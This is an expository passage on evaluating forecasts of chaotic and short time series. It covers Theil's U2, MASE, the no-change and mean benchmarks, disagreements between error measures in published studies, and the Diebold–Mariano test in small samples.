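### The mean forecast as a second benchmark

The error of the no-change forecast depends on how strongly the series is correlated with its own past. Let σ² be the variance of the series and ρ its autocorrelation at the forecast horizon h, meaning the correlation between y(t) and y(t + h). Then

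E(y(t + h) − y(t))² = σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ).

The mean forecast has an MSE of σ², so its U2 is

1/√(2(1 − ρ)).

The mean forecast has a U2 below 1 whenever ρ, the correlation between successive values, is below 0.5. For the logistic map, ρ is 0 and the mean forecast has a U2 of 0.71. A researcher who looked only at U2 might report a 29 percent improvement on the benchmark for a method that always predicts 0.5.

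The same problem affects real models. In the earlier example with an error of 0.01 radians in the starting angle, the model's RMSE seven steps ahead was 0.374. Always forecasting 0.5 does better, although the model's U2 of 0.75 looks like a clear success. On this map, any forecast with a U2 between 0.71 and 1 is worse than the constant 0.5.

Cook's alternating series is more extreme. Each value is the opposite of the last, so ρ is −1 and the mean forecast, which is always zero, has a U2 of 0.50. The mostly-zero forecast had 0.49. U2 correctly ranks it above the other forecast, but its score looks good almost entirely because the no-change benchmark does terribly on this series.

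If ρ is above 0.5, the no-change forecast is harder to beat than the mean forecast. A forecast therefore needs a lower RMSE than both benchmarks to show skill. Dividing RMSE by σ, the RMSE of the mean forecast, gives the normalized RMSE, which *Model scale versus domain knowledge in statistical forecasting of chaotic systems* (2023) includes among its measures. U2 equals the normalized RMSE divided by √(2(1 − ρ)). In a strict out-of-sample test, the mean has to come from the training data.

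A single benchmark can also replace both the mean and no-change forecasts. The damped forecast μ + ρ(y(t) − μ) moves part of the way from the last value back to the mean. Its MSE is σ²(1 − ρ²), which is never higher than that of either simple forecast. The damped forecast equals the mean forecast when ρ is 0 and approaches the no-change forecast as ρ approaches 1. However, it requires an estimate of ρ, so the benchmark is no longer free of fitting.

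### The effect of the sampling rate

The logistic map moves in steps, but most chaotic systems in nature change continuously, and the observer chooses how often to record them. Recording more often brings consecutive values closer together, which makes the no-change forecast more accurate.

A sine wave shows the size of the effect. With m samples per cycle, the one-step autocorrelation is cos(2π/m), and the no-change forecast has an RMSE of 2 sin(π/m) standard deviations. The table compares the no-change forecast with the mean forecast and with a model whose one-step RMSE is always 7 percent of the standard deviation.

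| Samples per cycle | RMSE of no change, in standard deviations | U2 of the mean forecast | U2 of the 7% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 1.6 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.31 | 3.2 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.063 | 16 | 1.11 |

With 100 samples per cycle, the model's U2 is above 1, so its forecasts are worse than repeating the last value, but only because the series changes very little in one step. A plot of the forecasts would still lie almost on top of the series. The normalized RMSE is 0.07 in every row.

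Even a very low U2 may mean little on such a series. Extending a straight line through the last two values by one step gives a U2 of 0.063 on the noise-free sine wave with 100 samples per cycle. That is about one-sixteenth of the no-change forecast's error, and the method uses no knowledge of the system. Estima, which publishes the econometrics program RATS, similarly warns in its manual that almost any reasonable method will score well below 1 on a series with a strong trend. A chaotic series has no lasting trend because it is bounded, but a short stretch can look like a trend if the samples are close together.

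A one-step U2 on a continuous system is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the sampling rate. On a smooth series with short steps, the one-step error of the no-change forecast is roughly proportional to the step length. If a model's own error stayed the same, moving from Zhang and Gilpin's 30 samples per Lyapunov time to the 100 of Lim and colleagues would roughly triple its U2.

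### Several steps ahead

For forecasts more than one step ahead, the denominator of U2 can be the error of the no-change forecast at the same horizon or at one step. Estima's program uses the error at the same horizon. In its manual's example for American gross national product, the RMSE rises from 0.0063 one quarter ahead to 0.0299 six quarters ahead. U2 stays almost the same, at 0.61 and 0.57, because the no-change forecast gets worse at about the same rate. With the one-step denominator, U2 at six quarters would be 2.87.

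Both calculations are legitimate, but only the first shows whether the model beats a no-change forecast at the same horizon. The second, like plain RMSE, shows how fast the model's errors grow, but it measures them in units of a typical one-step change, so a value of 2.87 does not mean the model has failed.

The choice between the same-horizon and one-step denominators makes no difference on the logistic map, because the no-change forecast has a long-run RMSE of 0.5 at every horizon. But on a sine wave with 100 samples per cycle, the mean forecast ten steps ahead has a U2 of 1.6 with the same-horizon denominator and 16 with the one-step denominator. Fifty steps ahead, which is half a cycle, the values are 0.50 and 16. After exactly one cycle the no-change forecast is perfect, so the same-horizon denominator is zero and the U2 of any imperfect forecast is infinite.

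A chaotic series may behave like this for a few cycles, but its autocorrelation usually dies out. The no-change forecast then reaches the √2 ceiling on RMSE. At that point, the mean forecast has a same-horizon U2 of 0.71, and a forecast that still varies like the series but is no longer correlated with it has a U2 of 1. With a one-step denominator, the long-horizon values depend on the sampling rate instead. *PSO-MISMO Modeling Strategy for Multi-Step-Ahead Time Series Prediction* (2014) uses a one-step denominator, with absolute errors, for forecasts up to 18 steps ahead. One of its three datasets comes from the logistic map and another from the Mackey–Glass equation, a continuous system with a time delay. Scores above 1 at long horizons would be a bad sign for the logistic map but could be harmless for Mackey–Glass.

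### MASE, the version for absolute errors

The mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which Hyndman and Koehler proposed in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, applies the same idea to MAE:

MASE = MAE of the forecast / ((1/(n − 1)) Σ abs(y(i) − y(i−1))).

The sum in the denominator runs over the n values of the training data. Unlike U2, MASE uses absolute errors, so it ranks forecasts on a single test as MAE does and favors forecasts of the median. It also computes the benchmark's error on the training data, whereas U2 computes it on the test data.

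Training data usually contain many values, while a test may contain only a few or even one, so a denominator computed from the training data is more stable. It is zero only if all the training values are the same. On the logistic map, it approaches 0.414 as the training data grow. The mean forecast then has a long-run MASE of 0.77, and a forecast that has lost track of the series has 0.98. A MASE slightly below 1 is therefore not a sign of skill, and neither is a U2 slightly below 1.

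The disadvantage is that the no-change forecast no longer scores exactly 1. In the five-value test, the training data are steps 0 to 8, whose average change is 0.457. The changes in the test are larger, 0.645 on average, so the no-change forecast has a MASE of 1.41. The constant forecasts 0.5 and 0 have MASEs of 0.80 and 1.14. With 1 as the threshold, the constant 0 would seem worse than the no-change forecast, although it has the lower MAE.

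This also happens with real data. Garland, James and Bradley (2014), in *Model-free quantification of time-series predictability*, forecast the processor load of a computer as it ran different programs. On one series, the no-change forecast had a MASE of 0.707 because the test data varied less than the training data. A standard linear model had a MASE of 0.713 on the same series, which looks like a 29 percent improvement over the no-change forecast but is slightly worse.

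Their results also show why a second benchmark is needed. The mean forecast had a MASE of 0.571 on a rapidly oscillating series from a simple program that repeatedly fills a matrix. Its MASE was 20.87 on a segment from a linear-algebra program, where the load changed little from one step to the next. A method that looks for similar episodes in the past tracked both series closely in plots, but its MASE was 0.050 on the first and 0.718 on the second. *Model-free quantification of time-series predictability* attributes this gap to the denominators of the two scores. Dividing the method's MASE by the mean forecast's gives 0.088 and 0.034, so by that standard the method did better on the second series.

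*A new method for choosing parameters in delay reconstruction-based forecast strategies* (Garland, James and Bradley, 2015) applies MASE to the Lorenz system and to a logistic map with a slightly different constant, and recommends it for fair comparisons across methods, horizons and scales. With a fixed one-step denominator, MASE does show how the error on one series grows with the horizon, but beyond one step, 1 is no longer the threshold for beating a no-change forecast.

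Garland and Bradley (2015), in *Prediction in Projection*, therefore introduced h-MASE, which scales h-step forecast errors by the errors of no-change forecasts over h steps. They warn against comparing its values across different h. They also state that h-MASE is always lower than MASE, because the no-change forecast gets worse as h grows. The no-change forecast does get worse for many smooth series over short horizons, but not for Cook's alternating series, where it is perfect two steps ahead and the h-MASE denominator falls from 2 to 1.41.

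The h-MASE formula also mixes absolute errors in the numerator with root mean squares in the denominator. On the logistic map, a no-change forecast over a long horizon would score about 0.82, so 1 is not the threshold for beating that forecast here either. Dividing the model's MAE by the no-change forecast's MAE, on the same test and at the same horizon, avoids both problems. This ratio is the exact counterpart of U2 for absolute errors and, like U2, should be reported alongside the mean forecast's score.

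## How often do the measures disagree in published forecasts?

In two forecast comparisons from 2026, the measures disagreed about which model was better in roughly one pair of models in ten. Most of those pairs were nearly tied. The exceptions were forecasts of annual sunspot numbers and weekly dengue cases, where a few very low or very high values in a short test probably determined the ranking.

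### Annual sunspot numbers

In *Quantum-classical hybrid models based on error correction for time series forecasting*, de Carvalho, Duarte and colleagues (2026) forecast seven well-known series one step ahead to find out whether quantum models can improve on ordinary neural networks. They used at most the first 150 values of each series, with half for training, a quarter for validation and the last quarter for testing. That leaves 37 or 38 test values for the sunspot numbers. They reported all errors on a scale from 0 to 1.

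The researchers compared three models. The single network is the best of three types of neural network. The classical pair adds a second network that forecasts the first one's errors and corrects them. The quantum-classical pair works the same way, but a model built on an adjustable quantum circuit makes the initial forecast. For each model, the researchers chose the version with the lowest MSE on the validation data.

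| Model | MSE | MAE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.0105 | 0.0885 | 110.82% |
| Classical pair | 0.0044 | 0.0650 | 62.01% |
| Quantum-classical pair | 0.0109 | 0.0768 | 58.95% |

The forecasts rank differently on each measure. The quantum-classical pair is last on MSE, second on MAE and first on MAPE. The single network's MAPE is above 100 percent, although its MAE is less than 9 percent of the scale.

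de Carvalho and colleagues also plotted how each measure accumulated over the test, so that each curve ends at the final score. The quantum-classical pair had the lowest accumulated error on all three measures until the last valley of the sunspot cycle. From there its errors grew, and squaring them was enough to push its MSE above that of both other models. Its MAE ended above the classical pair's but stayed below the single network's. MAPE jumped only in the valleys, which the quantum-classical pair forecast better than the others, so it kept its lead on that measure.

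The paper gives no calendar years, but the annual series starts in 1700, as *An Introductory Study on Time Series Modeling and Forecasting* (2013) shows. The first 150 values therefore end in 1849, and the test covers roughly 1812 to 1849. The last valley would then be the solar minimum of 1843. If the test had stopped a year before that minimum, the quantum-classical pair would have ranked first on all three measures.

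The lowest sunspot number in those years was 1.8, in 1823. If the researchers scaled the data by the maximum of the first 150 years, about 154, that value becomes roughly 0.012. An error of 0.065, the classical pair's average, would be about 560 percent of it and would add about 15 percentage points to the pair's MAPE, nearly a quarter of the total.

Some of the reversals depend on small differences. The quantum-classical pair's MSE is only 0.0004 higher than the single network's, which adds up to a total of 0.015 in squared error over the whole test. A single error of 0.12 would account for that, and 0.12 is not much larger than either model's RMSE, so dropping one year could reverse their order on MSE. The quantum-classical pair's MAPE lead over the classical pair is just as fragile, because a difference of about 0.013 between their errors in 1823 would be enough to produce it. Its MAE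 lead over the single network is more robust, adding up to 0.44 over the test, or between five and six average errors.

The gap between RMSE and MAE shows how much the errors varied in size. The classical pair has an RMSE of 0.066 and an MAE of 0.065, so its errors were nearly all about the same size. The quantum-classical pair has an RMSE of 0.104 and an MAE of 0.077, which fits the account of small errors at first and large ones at the end.

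On the other six series, which include monthly temperatures, milk production and car sales, all three measures rank the three models in the same order, and no model has a MAPE above 20 percent. The measures disagree on two of the 21 pairwise comparisons (three pairs of models on each of seven series), both for sunspots. This disagreement changes the paper's headline count, since the quantum-classical pair beats the single network on five of the seven series by MSE but on six by MAE or MAPE.

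Researchers dispute whether sunspot numbers are chaotic or a noisy cycle of irregular length. The very low values at the minima would distort MAPE in either case, so this example is better evidence about the effect of low values than about chaos.

### Weekly dengue cases

In *Turning Time Series into Algebraic Equations*, Madhurima Panja, Grace Younes and Tanujit Chakraborty tested 15 models on weekly dengue infections in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 1990 to 2013. They trained the models on 1,144 weeks and forecast each of the last 52 weeks one week ahead, using the previous four weeks as inputs. They classify the series as chaotic, with an estimated Lyapunov exponent of 0.001, but such a small positive value is weak evidence of chaos in noisy data.

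Three of the models combine many decision trees, which forecast by sorting past cases into groups. This report adds the last column of the table.

| Model | Symmetric MAPE | RMSE | MAE | RMSE / MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 24.27% | 32.62 | 21.99 | 1.48 |
| Random forest | 25.21% | 25.46 | 20.08 | 1.27 |
| XGBoost | 27.58% | 28.09 | 22.16 | 1.27 |

Among these three, LightGBM ranks first on symmetric MAPE, second on MAE and last on RMSE. Its RMSE is 28 percent higher than the random forest's.

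The most likely explanation is that LightGBM missed a few outbreak weeks badly and was slightly more accurate when cases were low. This is an inference from the totals, but two details support it. LightGBM had the highest ratio of RMSE to MAE of all 15 models, so its errors were the most uneven. The paper also notes that the tree-based models did poorly on sudden outbreaks.

A rough calculation shows that the explanation can account for gaps of this size. Over 52 weeks, LightGBM's squared errors add up to about 21,600 more than the random forest's, while its absolute errors add up to only 99 cases more. If all the extra squared error came from one week, LightGBM would have missed that week by at least 147 cases. That is a large error, since the test data span only about 228 cases, judging by the paper's range-scaled MAE.

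Suppose instead that there were five outbreak weeks with 200 cases each, and that LightGBM forecast 120 while the random forest forecast 154. Their errors would be 80 and 46 cases, and the difference would account for nearly all of LightGBM's extra squared error. Over those five weeks, LightGBM's total absolute error would be 170 cases higher than the random forest's. Since it is only 99 higher for the whole year, it must have been about 71 cases lower over the remaining weeks.

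Symmetric MAPE gives those 71 cases more weight. Each outbreak week adds 24 percentage points more to LightGBM's total error than to the random forest's, or 120 points in all. In a week with about 40 cases, reducing the error by one case lowers the percentage error by about 2.5 points, so 71 cases lower LightGBM's total by nearly 180. Averaged over 52 weeks, the net difference would put LightGBM ahead by about 1.1 points, compared with the reported gap of 0.94.

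The 15 models form 105 pairs, and in nine of them symmetric MAPE, RMSE and MAE do not all rank the two models in the same order. In seven of the nine, the two models are within 5 percent of each other on every measure. The other two pairs are LightGBM with the random forest and LightGBM with XGBoost. A small neural network that learns a readable equation ranks first on all three measures.

The ratio of RMSE to MAE helps explain why the two measures seldom disagree. They can rank two models in opposite orders only if this ratio differs between the models by a larger factor than their MAEs do. Across the 15 models, the ratio runs from 1.26 to 1.48, a factor of 1.18, so any model with an MAE more than 18 percent higher than another's must also have a higher RMSE. No such limit applies to MAPE, because the weight it gives an error also depends on the actual value. On the sunspot numbers, the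 classical pair has an RMSE 36 percent lower than the quantum-classical pair's but a higher MAPE.

The same paper forecasts the sea-surface temperature in part of the Pacific that scientists watch for El Niño. Symmetric MAPE and MAE are almost proportional there because the temperature always stays near 27°C. RMSE reverses the order of several pairs of models, including LightGBM and four of the equation-based models, but by only 0.01 degrees in LightGBM's case.

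### Theil's U alongside the other measures

Fewer published forecasts report Theil's U together with the other measures, and the coefficient needs checking before a reversal in the models' ranking can be interpreted. *An Introductory Study on Time Series Modeling and Forecasting* reports five measures for forecasts of the number of lynx trapped each year in northern Canada, an irregular series that researchers often use to test nonlinear models. It takes logarithms of the data, then trains four models on 100 years and tests them on 14.

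| Model | MSE | MAE | RMSE | MAPE | Reported U | RMSE / U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR | 0.0051 | 0.059 | 0.072 | 1.95% | 0.0075 | 9.6 |
| Neural network | 0.0127 | 0.067 | 0.113 | 2.39% | 0.0178 | 6.3 |
| ARMA | 0.0165 | 0.097 | 0.129 | 3.41% | 0.0134 | 9.6 |
| Support vector machine | 0.0527 | 0.173 | 0.230 | 5.81% | 0.0240 | 9.6 |

The neural network has a lower MSE, RMSE, MAE and MAPE than ARMA, a standard linear model, but a higher Theil's U.

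This reversal is almost certainly a calculation error. The printed formula for U divides RMSE by the product of the root mean squares of the forecasts and the actual values, whereas U1 divides it by their sum. The last column shows the denominator implied for each model. It is about 9.6 for three models, which fits the product of two numbers near 3.1, but 6.3 for the neural network, which is close to their sum. With the same denominator as the others, the neural network would have a U of about 0.012 and rank ahead of ARMA. All five measures would then agree, even though the test has only 14 values.

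Taking logarithms also makes the forecasts look more accurate by MAPE than they are. An average error of 0.059 in the base-10 logarithm corresponds to an error of about 14 percent in the number of lynx, but the reported MAPE is 1.95 percent.

Sarveswararao and Ravi (2020), in *ATM Cash demand forecasting in an Indian Bank*, treated daily ATM withdrawals as chaotic and scored 30-day tests with symmetric MAPE, Theil's U and a measure of whether forecasts moved in the right direction. They counted a series as chaotic if its Lyapunov exponent was zero or more, a criterion that a regular weekly cycle would also meet. A random forest had the best symmetric MAPE, but two deep-learning models were about as good by a t-test. With differences that small, it would not be surprising if another measure ranked the models differently.

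### Benchmarks with many chaotic systems

The measures agree much more in larger benchmarks. *Model scale versus domain knowledge in statistical forecasting of chaotic systems* (William Gilpin, 2023) compared 24 methods on 135 simulated systems, using symmetric MAPE and more than a dozen other measures.

Gilpin found that MASE gave nearly the same ranking as symmetric MAPE, and that weighted MAPE agreed with the other measures. Normalized RMSE also gave a consistent ranking, except that neural ordinary differential equations, which learn a system's equation of motion, did slightly better. Rank correlation between forecasts and actual values, which ignores the size of errors, slightly favored a method that fits products of past values. MSE, MAE and ordinary MAPE behaved much like the measures Gilpin discusses in detail.

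Some measures became very large at long horizons, which limited their usefulness. Several methods, including a basic recurrent neural network, produced forecasts that left the bounded region the system stays in. Symmetric MAPE is capped, so unlike RMSE and MASE, it does not reflect how far outside that region a forecast went.

The ranking changed more when Gilpin compared statistical properties instead of individual values. Neural ordinary differential equations forecast values comparatively poorly but reproduced the largest Lyapunov exponent well. The agreement therefore applies mainly to measures of point forecast error.

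*Turning Time Series into Algebraic Equations*, a more recent paper, compares methods on 132 simulated systems, with 200 one-step forecasts for each. SyTF, a method that evolves short equations, has the best average rank on both RMSE and symmetric MAPE. SyTF and an extended version of it have the lowest median errors on all four measures. Changing the data mattered more than changing the measure. For each of two other series, dengue cases and Pacific temperatures, a single model other than SyTF wins on every measure.

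Several other recent benchmarks cannot show such disagreements because they score each set of forecasts with only one measure of point error. *Predicting the Unpredictable* combines symmetric MAPE with two measures of the system's long-run geometry and distribution. Lim and colleagues use symmetric MAPE and the valid prediction time, which they calculate from symmetric MAPE. Liu and colleagues use symmetric MAPE for forecasts of simulated systems and MAE for weather forecasts.

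Simulated benchmarks may also overstate how often the measures will agree on real data. Gilpin's best methods stayed accurate for about 14 Lyapunov times on average, but Durstewitz and colleagues point out that results of several Lyapunov times, including Gilpin's, come from models trained and tested on noise-free data. Without noise, a good method can be far more accurate than a poor one, which makes it hard to reverse their ranking by changing the measure. Noise sets a minimum error for every method, so the errors of the better methods end up closer together. This should make disagreements between measures more common, although none of these benchmarks tests it directly.

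### Why large averages agree more often than single tests

When forecasts are tested on a single value, MSE, MAE, MAPE and U2 always rank them the same way, because each measure increases with the absolute error. The measures can disagree only when they combine errors from different times. MSE then depends most on the largest errors, and MAPE on the errors where the actual values are lowest, so each measure's ranking can depend on a different handful of observations.

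If those observations favor different models by chance, averaging over more series makes the disagreement less likely. Suppose one method is truly better on both measures by 0.3 standard deviations of the chance variation between tests, and this variation is normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 between the measures. The table shows how often the two measures would then have different winners.

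| Number of independent series averaged | Chance of different winners |
|---|---|
| 1 | 32% |
| 10 | 20% |
| 100 | 0.3% |

*Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1992) ranked 11 forecasting methods on annual business and economic series, using six error measures that included RMSE and MAPE. The rankings differed between measures, with an average rank correlation of 0.34 on 18 series and 0.68 on 90. A rank correlation is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

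Even the same measure gave different rankings on different small samples. When Armstrong and Collopy split the 90 series into five groups of 18, the MAPE rankings from different groups had an average correlation of 0.49, and the RMSE rankings only 0.26. Within one group, the correlation between the RMSE and MAPE rankings was 0.44. Much of the apparent disagreement between measures may therefore be chance variation that also affects any single measure. The RMSE rankings were less consistent partly because the series differed in scale.

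The agreement between RMSE and MAPE improved only to 0.51 on all 90 series, so more data did not make these two interchangeable.

*On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures*, a large study by Diamantis Koutsandreas and three colleagues (2022), found only small discrepancies between measures. They were smallest between measures of the same category, such as percentage errors or scaled errors. The study compares the methods' average ranks, which makes the measures more likely to agree. A terrible forecast on one series can do no more than rank a method last on that series, whereas in an average of squared or percentage errors it could outweigh hundreds of other results.

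Averaging over more data makes disagreement more certain, however, when different methods have the lowest expected error on different measures. On the logistic map, a constant forecast of 0.5 has a lower expected RMSE than a constant forecast of zero, but a higher expected MAPE. The same can happen with realistic models if one forecasts the mean and another the median, or if one smooths its forecasts and another does not. The agreement in large benchmarks suggests that the methods they compare differ more in skill than in such choices. Two versions of the same model, one trained on MSE and the other on MAE, might still rank differently on the two measures.

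## How should one choose measures for a short out-of-sample test?

For a short test, the choice of measure should depend on the purpose of the forecast and the nature of the data, because a dozen errors are too few to guide the choice. They also show little about which of two models is better. With 12 test values, even the MSE of the mean forecast on the logistic map has a standard error of about 20 percent, and the MSE of a good model three steps ahead is far less certain.

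### Decisions to make before scoring

The first step is to decide how much loss an error causes, since that determines the forecast's target and the measure that suits it. Without knowing the exact loss, it is enough to decide whether one error of 10 is worse than ten errors of 1. If it is, RMSE is the better choice, and if the two are equally bad, MAE is. When the loss from each error is known, including any extra loss from forecasting too low, that loss is a better score than any of the five measures.

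Next, the forecaster should check whether the scale has a meaningful zero and how close the training data come to it. Using only the training data keeps the test values from influencing the choice. It helps to divide the largest absolute value by the smallest, because MAPE can weight one error more heavily than another of the same size by up to that ratio. For a series between 100 and 150, the ratio is 1.5. In the five-value test of the logistic map it was about 4,000, which rules MAPE out.

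The horizons should depend on how the forecast will be used. A grid operator who schedules power plants a day ahead needs a model that forecasts well at 24 hours, not just at one. Converting a horizon to Lyapunov times shows how much a small initial error is likely to grow, typically about twentyfold over three Lyapunov times. But Durstewitz and colleagues warn that a Lyapunov exponent cannot be reasonably computed from a short piece of a series, so without long training data it is safer to state horizons in hours or steps. The forecaster should also fix the horizons in advance. In the earlier example with an error in the starting angle, the model went from beating the mean forecast to losing to it within two steps, so a forecaster who chose the horizon afterwards could choose which result to report.

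The forecaster should also write down the main measure before seeing any scores. Other measures can still serve as checks. Either all models or none should be trained to minimize the main measure. Hewamalage and colleagues describe papers in which the new method was trained on absolute error and its competitors on squared error, and all were then compared on MAE. Part of the new method's lead may then come from its training target.

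Every test needs both the mean forecast and the no-change forecast as benchmarks, since either can be very weak on a particular series. The safe way to use them is to divide the forecast's total error by the benchmark's, as U2 does. According to *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, dividing each error by the benchmark's error at the same moment gives ratios with an undefined mean and infinite variance, because the benchmark's error is sometimes close to zero.

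Finally, each horizon should have its own score. In the example with the starting angle, the last three steps would contribute 91 percent of the MSE averaged over steps 1 to 9, and at those steps the model was already less accurate than the mean forecast.

### How little a dozen errors show

The sampling error of the MSE can be calculated exactly for the mean forecast of the logistic map. At angle φ the squared error is cos² φ/4, which averages 1/8. Its variance is

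3/128 − 1/64 = 1/128,

so its standard deviation is 0.088, or 71 percent of the average. Squared errors at different steps are uncorrelated on this map. The standard error of the MSE over N steps is therefore 71 percent divided by √N, which is 20 percent for 12 test values and 7 percent for 100. Reducing it to 5 percent takes 200 values. The standard error of the RMSE is about half as large in relative terms.

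Two models can differ in MSE by chance. To estimate how large this gap could be, Ashley (2003), in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, simulated a million pairs of error series from models that were equally accurate in the long run. The table shows the ratio between the two MSEs that only 5 percent of the pairs exceeded.

| Errors of the two models | 10 forecasts | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
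|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 3.18 | 2.16 | 1.70 | 1.45 | 1.29 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 2.77 | 1.96 | 1.59 | 1.38 | 1.25 |
| Correlation of 0.9 | 1.69 | 1.41 | 1.27 | 1.18 | 1.12 |
| Correlation of 0.5, and 0.9 between successive errors | 4.69 | 3.78 | 3.05 | 2.40 | 1.91 |

If one model's MSE is 20 percent lower than another's, the ratio of the larger MSE to the smaller is 1.25. When the correlation between the models' errors is 0.5, it takes 160 forecasts for this difference to be statistically significant. Ashley concludes that more than 100 forecasts are typically necessary.

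The third row is the most encouraging for chaotic series. Two good models that start from the same slightly wrong reading tend to make similar errors, because the system amplifies the initial error in the same way for both. Comparing their scores then cancels much of the luck in the test. This works only if both models forecast the same values from the same origins, so comparing a new model with a published score from another test loses the advantage.

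The figures in the table assume normally distributed errors. When Ashley used a distribution with more extreme values, the threshold for ten unrelated forecasts rose from 3.18 to 4.50. Even when most forecast errors on a chaotic series are small, a few are large, so the table may be too optimistic for such a series.

### Rolling origins and overlapping forecasts

A test from a single forecast origin covers only one starting point on the attractor, the set of states that a system settles into and keeps visiting. The difficulty of forecasting varies greatly from point to point. On the logistic map, an accurate model tested five steps ahead from a single origin at 0.2 would have an RMSE about a fifth of the long-run figure. From an origin at 0.001, the same model's RMSE would be more than ten times as large.

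Rolling the origin forward gives several forecasts at each horizon, from different parts of the attractor, but it cannot test forecasts in parts that the test data never reach. Durstewitz and colleagues point out that many systems have more than one attractor and that noise can push them from one to another. A test on data from near one attractor does not show how accurate forecasts would be near the others.

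The time a test covers matters more than the number of forecast origins. If a series has 100 samples per Lyapunov time, 100 successive origins cover only one Lyapunov time, and a Lorenz series might never leave one wing during the test. Spacing the origins further apart within the same stretch of data, as some versions of the method do, saves computation, but only a longer stretch adds new states.

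The forecaster must also decide whether to refit the model at each origin or only give it the latest values. Refitting tests a method, including how it learns from new data, while keeping the parameters fixed tests one fitted model. A comparison should make the same choice for every model.

Forecasts more than one step ahead overlap, so their errors are not independent. Suppose a forecaster knows the logistic rule but misreads each state by the same tiny amount, randomly up or down, and forecasts three steps ahead from every step. The forecast from step 10 runs to step 13, and the one from step 11 runs to step 14. They share two of their three steps, so if the error grows quickly during those two steps, both forecasts are poor. The exact solution gives a correlation of 0.54 between the squared errors of neighboring forecasts, 0.20 for forecasts made two steps apart, and zero for those made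 three or more steps apart, because they do not overlap.

The same limit applies to ordinary random series. Coroneo and Iacone (2025) explain in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* that the errors of the best possible forecasts q steps ahead are correlated over at most q − 1 steps.

On the logistic map, 100 successive three-step forecasts give an estimate of the MSE about as precise as 40 independent ones would, because the forecasts overlap. Using only every third forecast would leave 34, so it is slightly better to use all 100 and allow for the correlation. The table gives the resulting standard error as a percentage of the true MSE.

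| Forecast | 12 forecasts | 100 forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.5 | 20% | 7% |
| Accurate model, one step ahead | 20% | 7% |
| Accurate model, two steps ahead | 51% | 18% |
| Accurate model, three steps ahead | 92% | 33% |

A test with 12 forecasts, each three steps ahead, gives little more than the order of magnitude of the MSE. A short test often misses the few starting states from which errors grow very fast, which makes the model look better than it is.

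### The Diebold–Mariano test

Diebold and Mariano (1995), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*, proposed a test of whether two forecasts are equally accurate. It works with almost any measure that averages a loss over individual errors, such as MSE or MAE, and it allows the two forecasts' errors to be correlated with each other and over time. To compare two models on RMSE or U2, one applies the test to squared errors.

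The test starts from the difference in loss at each time,

d(t) = L(e₁(t)) − L(e₂(t)),

where e₁ and e₂ are the two forecasts' errors and L is the loss, for instance the square. If the forecasts are equally accurate, d(t) averages zero in the long run. Let d̄ be its average over the T forecasts in the test. To judge whether d̄ is far from zero, one needs its sampling error, which depends on how much d(t) varies and on how strongly successive values are correlated. For forecasts h steps ahead, the usual estimate is

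ω² = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + … + γ₍h−1₎),

where γ₀ is the variance of d(t) in the test and γⱼ is its covariance with the value j steps earlier. The sum stops at h − 1 because forecasts further apart do not overlap. The test statistic is

DM = √T · d̄/ω,

and a value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5 percent level in a long test.

In a short test, this procedure finds too many differences. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, introduced a correction that multiplies DM by

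√((T + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/T)/T)

and replaces 1.96 with the threshold from Student's t distribution with T − 1 degrees of freedom, which is higher for small T. With 12 forecasts three steps ahead, the factor is 0.79 and the threshold is 2.20. For one-step forecasts, the corrected test is simply the ordinary paired t-test on the loss differences.

Comparing the no-change forecast with the constant 0.5 on steps 9 to 13 shows how the correction affects a five-value test. With squared errors, the loss differences are 0.100, 0.538, 0.127, −0.004 and 0.750. Their average is 0.302 and ω is 0.290, so DM is 2.33, which looks significant. The correction reduces DM to 2.08 and raises the threshold to 2.78, and the p-value becomes 0.11.

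With absolute errors, the loss differences are 0.098, 0.462, 0.352, −0.004 and 0.500, which vary less relative to their average. The corrected statistic is 2.81 and the p-value is 0.048. The same five pairs of forecasts therefore differ significantly on MAE but not on MSE, although the constant is better on both in the long run. This is another reason to choose the loss in advance.

With percentage errors, a significance test can fail to detect even a very large gap between forecasts. Here the constant forecast 0.5 had about 400 times the MAPE of the constant 0, yet the corrected statistic is almost 1 and the p-value is 0.37. Nearly the whole gap comes from step 13. When one loss difference outweighs all the others, the one-step statistic is always close to 1 or −1, however large that difference is. The high p-value is appropriate because one extreme value is weak evidence.

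A longer test does help with squared errors. On the logistic map, the no-change forecast's long-run MSE is twice that of a constant forecast of 0.5. The difference between their squared errors averages 0.125, with a standard deviation of 0.265. With 12 forecasts, the expected difference is therefore only 1.6 standard errors, below the significance threshold of 2.2. It takes about 20 forecasts for the expected difference to reach the threshold, and more to detect it reliably.

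### Where the test breaks down

For forecasts more than one step ahead, the estimate ω² can be negative, which makes the statistic impossible to compute. This happens because the covariances in the sum may be negative and are poorly estimated. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, simulated how often it happens when the forecasts are equally accurate. For forecasts six steps ahead with uncorrelated errors, the estimate was negative 42 percent of the time with 8 forecasts, 22 percent with 16 and about 2 percent with 64.

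Diebold and Mariano suggested treating a negative variance estimate as zero, which always makes the difference significant. In the same simulations, using that rule with 8 six-step forecasts led to equally accurate forecasts being judged different 47 percent of the time, when the intended rate was 10 percent. For multi-step forecasts, Harvey and colleagues recommend another version of the test, which estimates the sampling error from the slowest fluctuations in the loss differences and can never give a negative variance. For one-step forecasts, where the variance estimate cannot be negative, they prefer the corrected Diebold–Mariano test because it detects more real differences.

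Even there, the test needs very large differences to work on a handful of forecasts. With 8 one-step forecasts, it had about a 70 percent chance of detecting a difference when one model's MSE was 12 times the other's. A ratio of 3 was enough with 32 forecasts, and a ratio of 2 with 64. These figures are for a 10 percent significance level and models with unrelated errors.

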